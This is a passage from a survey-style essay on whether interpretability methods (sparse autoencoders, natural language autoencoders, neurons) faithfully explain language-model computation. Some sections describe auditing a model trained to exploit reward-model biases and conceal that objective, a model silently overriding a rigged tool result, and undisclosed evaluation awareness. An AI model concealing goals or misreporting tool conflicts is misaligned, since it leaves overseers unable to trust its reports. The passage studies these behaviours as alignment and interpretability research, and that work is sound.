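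Real SAEs are too small to contain every atom, and their reconstructions are only approximate. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be how often atom $i$ is active, with the atoms sorted from most to least frequent. A dictionary with $m$ features and the right sparsity, trained to near the lowest possible error, will recover every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

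where $C$ is a constant. An atom is safe if it is common compared with all the atoms that don't fit. The guarantee covers few features in practice. Suppose frequencies fall with the square of the rank, so that the tenth atom is a hundredth as common as the first. The sum is then about $1/m$ on the same scale, and even if $C$ were 1, a dictionary of 16,384 features would be sure to recover only the 128 most common atoms. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak and report that SAEs recover many more atoms in simulations.

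The theory predicts that larger SAEs should keep the features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26–59% of the features matched. Directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, matched in at most 15% of cases.

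They also offer a more hopeful account of feature splitting. A small SAE had a feature that fired on words beginning with "a". In medium-sized SAEs, features for narrower groups, such as words beginning with "ab", replaced it. The largest SAE had both the general feature and the narrow ones. The general feature no longer disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active features as the largest, so making them too sparse may have caused the loss.

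These results are compatible with the negative ones. An SAE can keep 70% of a smaller SAE's features while most of its additional features are unstable, and Lim and colleagues' 64% is close to that. Sparsity also mattered in both studies. The findings differ more on frequency. Peng and colleagues found that frequent features were more likely to persist, consistent with the recovery principle, but frequency was a weak predictor for Lim and colleagues. The settings also differ considerably. Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested the residual stream of a language model, where most SAE attributions are made, and their theory assumes that no two atoms always occur together.

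### Why a stable feature can still be unfaithful

Running PCA repeatedly on the same data gives the same directions, apart from their signs, but few researchers would call those directions the steps of a model's computation. SAEs can also repeat the same mistake from every random start, such as merging two features into one because they always fire together.

Stability across different texts is stronger evidence, since it rules out quirks of one dataset. But a feature might recur just because food or music is a common topic. Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 features whose activations matched between the SAEs of their two embedding models. This suggests that both models represent many of the same concepts, but it isn't evidence that either model uses them to compute anything.

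A feature can be unstable without being false. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features tend to lie in small groups of dimensions that recur from one SAE to the next. Two SAEs may therefore capture the same information but divide it into different features. An attribution to the whole group could be sound, but an attribution to one feature in it would depend on which SAE the researcher trained.

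Features matched across SAEs can still receive conflicting attributions. Suppose features A and B, from different SAEs, have a cosine similarity of 0.7. Moving the activation vector one unit along A's direction raises the logit of "to" by 0.1. Moving it one unit along the part of B's direction perpendicular to A lowers the logit by 0.2. Moving it one unit along B then changes the logit by $0.7 \times 0.1 - 0.71 \times 0.2 \approx -0.07$. A therefore promotes "to" and B suppresses it, even though the usual threshold counts them as the same feature and they may well have the same label.

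Lim et al., Ghosh et al. and Peng et al. all match features by direction or activation. A more relevant test for attribution would be to ablate each feature in a matched pair, in the same model and on the same prompts, and compare the changes in the output. If the effects differed, at least one of the two attributions would depend on the SAE and not only on the model.

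## Whether explanations that prove useful are thereby validated

The scores and baselines described so far are attempts to judge an explanation directly. Researchers can instead use the explanation for a practical task, such as removing a bias from a classifier or finding a model's hidden objective, and measure their success without knowing the true mechanism. Marks and colleagues write that dictionaries and circuits are hard to evaluate in any other way. The argument is that a false explanation should eventually lead people to make the wrong change.

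A direction can be useful without being a unit that the model uses. Suppose a model stores gender along a direction $g$, while an SAE has learned two features with directions $(g+u)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(g-u)/\sqrt{2}$, where $u$ is unrelated to gender and at right angles to $g$. When both features fire equally strongly, the $u$ parts cancel, and the features add up to a multiple of $g$. Ablating both then removes gender completely, although the model uses neither of them as a unit. Failure on a task doesn't show that an explanation is wrong either, because a correct explanation can be useless for a task that a simpler method does better.

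### Removing a bias by hand

The earliest well-known success is SHIFT, the debiasing method that SAEBench's SCR score automates. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations, using the biographies of male professors and female nurses described earlier. Nothing in that data showed whether the classifier should rely on profession or gender. They then took these steps:

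1. They found the circuit behind the classifier's accuracy, which contained 67 SAE features.
2. They inspected the texts that activated each feature most strongly and the tokens that ablating it affected most. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, such as one that promotes female-associated words in biographies of women.
3. They ablated those 55 features.
4. In one version, they then retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

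The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so a classifier that ignores gender would predict gender correctly 50% of the time. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among these four groups.

| | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
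| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Concept bottleneck probing, the main baseline, classifies a text by how close the model's representation is to a list of concept vectors.

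The retraining result is the most informative. Gender still predicted every label in the training data, so retraining would probably have restored the bias if the classifier could still have read gender from the activations. Instead, gender accuracy fell a little further, which is good evidence that the ablated features together carried nearly all the gender information the classifier could use.

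SHIFT's success is weaker evidence for the individual labels. To use SHIFT, a person only has to decide whether a feature concerns profession. Someone who mislabeled a women's names feature as a female pronouns feature would still ablate it, and the result would be the same. The 55 ablated features were most of the circuit. Ablating 55 features at random would leave only about two of the 12 judged relevant, so comparing SHIFT with random ablations would show how much the human judgment contributed.

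Marks and colleagues gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons. But they didn't try the activations inside the MLP layers, which worked much better in Arora and colleagues' circuits, so the comparison doesn't show that SHIFT needs an SAE.

### Comparisons with simple baselines

The SHIFT experiment had no labels that separated gender from profession. When such labels exist, SAEs can be compared with methods that use them, and two groups found in 2025 that those methods usually performed better.

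In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary classifiers built on raw activations, using 113 datasets. They focused on conditions where interpretable features might help: little training data, rare classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from the ordinary classifiers alone and then from both kinds. SAE classifiers did better on some datasets, but including them did not consistently improve results. SAE features also helped reveal mislabelled data and spurious correlations, but simple methods without SAEs could do the same.

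Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests missing from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds, while a single SAE feature did much worse. About 20 features together fit the training data but did distinctly worse on new kinds of requests. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team gave SAE research a lower priority as a result.

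These results don't show that the features are false. A probe can use whichever direction in the activations best matches people's labels, and the model may have no single unit for what people call harmful intent. However, DeepMind also found that a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions did worse on new kinds of requests than one trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore lost some of the relevant information, and an attribution that listed only its features would omit it.

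Defenders replied that these tests used SAEs for the wrong purpose. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that SAEs do poorly when people already know what they are looking for, but argue that SAEs are good at suggesting concepts nobody had thought to label. SHIFT fits this description, since the person inspecting the features doesn't need to know about the gender bias in advance. But discovery is an even weaker test of faithfulness, because a badly divided feature can still suggest a correct hypothesis. Arad and colleagues, replying to the poor results on AxBench, show that some features steer well, but not that the model uses them as units.

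### A planted objective as a partial answer key

An audit tests whether people can use interpretability to find something that nobody has told them to look for. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model. They first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered the hidden objective. The fourth was the only team without access to the model's weights and training data.

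The researchers know what they trained the model to do, but not which features or steps produce the behaviour, so an auditor can correctly identify the behaviour from an unfaithful explanation.

There is some evidence that SAEs can be useful for reasons other than faithfulness to the model's computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, in which AI agents audited the same kind of model. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the synthetic documents but failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an SAE may work partly as a complicated "semantic search" for incriminating data. If so, the successful audits depended on the SAE's training data and are little evidence that it described the model's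 computation correctly.

Their own method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes an activation vector in a few paragraphs of text. It uses two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser reads the vector $h$ and writes a description $t$, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(t) \rVert_2^2$$

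where $\text{AR}(t)$ is the reconstructor's output. The finished NLAs explain 60–80% of the variance. Nothing in this objective requires the text to be true, or even readable. The readable style comes from an earlier stage of training, in which both copies learned from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. The instructions for these summaries asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in a text, so the NLA started out by imitating plausible guesses.

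For the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text without the synthetic documents. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if its report established that the model knew its biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents with an NLA could win without access to any training data, whereas SAEs did not reliably raise the win rate in any condition. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for the general idea of reward-model bias. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which included the synthetic documents, they often found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave no further benefit.

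The NLA's success doesn't establish that its descriptions were faithful. Both of its halves began as copies of the audited model, so their weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. The verbaliser might have recognised chocolate in a recipe and supplied the phrase "known reward model biases" from its weights, even if the activation didn't contain that idea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as bringing out knowledge latent in the model, which is enough for an auditor but doesn't require reading the activation correctly. They also changed an earlier rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which may have favoured the NLA somewhat.

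The SAE's failure is just as ambiguous. Its chocolate feature may have accurately described part of the mechanism without explaining why the model added chocolate, which is what the auditor needed to know.

### Checking explanations of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used NLAs to investigate unplanned behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no known correct answers to compare the explanations with, so they checked the explanations in other ways.

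The most convincing check came from the training data. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and later found such examples. This strongly supports their account of where the behaviour came from, but gives less support to the account of what the model computed on that prompt, because the same data could have caused the behaviour through many different mechanisms.

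The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change the model's output. At the end of a poem's first line, the NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is weak evidence of a plan, because a steering vector that contains "mouse" might make the model more likely to write that word whether or not it had planned the rhyme.

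A second steering experiment avoids the problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a steering vector that made odd answers much more common and was more effective than a random vector. Neither word names a number, so the effect probably depended on how the model represented the reward. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

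#### When two methods agree

In another case, a calculation tool was rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's description suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance. An attribution graph built from SAE features also showed that a feature for "ends with 91" fired on the original problem. More generally, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features usually supported the NLA's descriptions.

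Such agreement is weaker evidence if the methods tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each method reports a concept 90% of the time when the model uses it, and 30% of the time when the concept is merely present in the activation. If their errors are independent, agreement multiplies the odds that the model uses the concept by $(0.9/0.3)^2 = 9$. If they always err together, the factor is $0.9/0.3 = 3$, the same as for one method alone. SAEs and NLAs both learn to reconstruct activations, so both may report information that the model carries but doesn't use. The graph adds more than a list of active features would, because it estimates effects on the output, but it still depends on how the SAE divides activations into features.

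The same concern applies to evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description suggested it. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts met it, and both were about designing evaluations.

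The researchers then changed how likely the model should be to suspect a test. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it the same, though several differences were within the noise. Steering towards or away from evaluation awareness also moved the measure in the expected direction. But the researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may only have described the added vector. The realism test has a similar weakness, because an NLA that only described the style of the text would also give a lower reading after the rewrite. These checks support Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' claim that the measure is useful for comparing conditions, but they are weaker evidence that the model believed it was being tested.

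Some of an NLA's claims are about the input text, so a reader can check them, and many of these are false. On a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about broad themes were more accurate than specific ones, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. It is uncertain whether these patterns also hold for claims about the model's reasoning, which nobody can check against the text.

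### Whether ordinary neurons close the gap

SAEs, transcoders and NLAs are separate models that researchers train to describe the model under study. Goodfire argues that training a second model is often unnecessary because ordinary MLP neurons are already interpretable. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job. About 7% more had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

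Cammarata also disputes the evidence that turned the field away from neurons. In an early image model, a feature for cars seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons, and researchers including Cammarata took this as superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, so the network wasn't storing the car there. On this view, most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started out detecting one thing and came to detect related things. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

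That explanation is plausible, but it makes "one job" a flexible standard. Someone who didn't know the intermediate step would probably call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, and a determined reader might find similar links in a random collection of texts. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and how many weak activations one includes.

If neurons are the right units, one serious problem disappears, because there is no reconstruction error or choice between dictionaries, and the component in the explanation certainly exists in the model. But the description of what the neuron does could still be wrong, and later layers might use a group of neurons as a single unit.

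#### How Goodfire tested the descriptions

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP networks called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced which upstream neurons drove each neuron and which downstream neurons used its output. They grouped these patterns into "modes" and found that most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

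AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the ablated neuron recovered 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired.
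- A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is the weakest evidence, because random text rarely resembles what the neuron responds to. Texts that nearly fit the description would be a harder test. The simulation is much better evidence, since it tests whether the description can replace the neuron inside the model. It covers only strong activations, but those seem to have most of the effect. The new texts show that the description identifies something that activates the neuron, but other things may activate it too.

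Random directions are an important control here because Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs score almost as well as trained ones on AutoInterp. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes. The agents' descriptions need the same control, with equal effort spent on random directions and neurons. If descriptions of random directions scored nearly as well on prediction and simulation, the scores would reflect the agents' skill more than any special property of neurons.

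#### Other evidence and objections

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach similar conclusions by examining what neurons add to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels and another about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron seems to have two functions judging by its inputs, but only one judging by its output. An automated description of when it fires didn't mention "John". So a label can miss what a unit does, as Arad and colleagues found with SAE features, even when the unit is certainly real.

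The sparsity result looks less favourable in other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss within Goodfire's 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% for the share of active neurons kept also leaves out the shared expert, which is active on every token. Including the shared expert's neurons raises that share to about 18% for the same model and procedure.

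In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorts tokens. Neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the tokens instead. It is unclear whether this applies to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

The neuron descriptions may still be correct, but an explanation that needs hundreds of thousands of neurons for one token would be very hard to read, so researchers would have to group or omit most of them. A grouping is another hypothesis about the mechanism, so it would bring back part of the gap between the explanation and the model.

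The choice of test text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters argues that interpretability should help people anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and proposes testing Goodfire's methods on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. Many tests of SAE features also lack this baseline.

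Neurons have also proved useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do and help auditors find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. SAE features perform broadly similarly, though they are weaker in auditing. But neurons and SAE features often divide the same computation differently. When they do, success at these tasks can't show which division, if either, the model uses.
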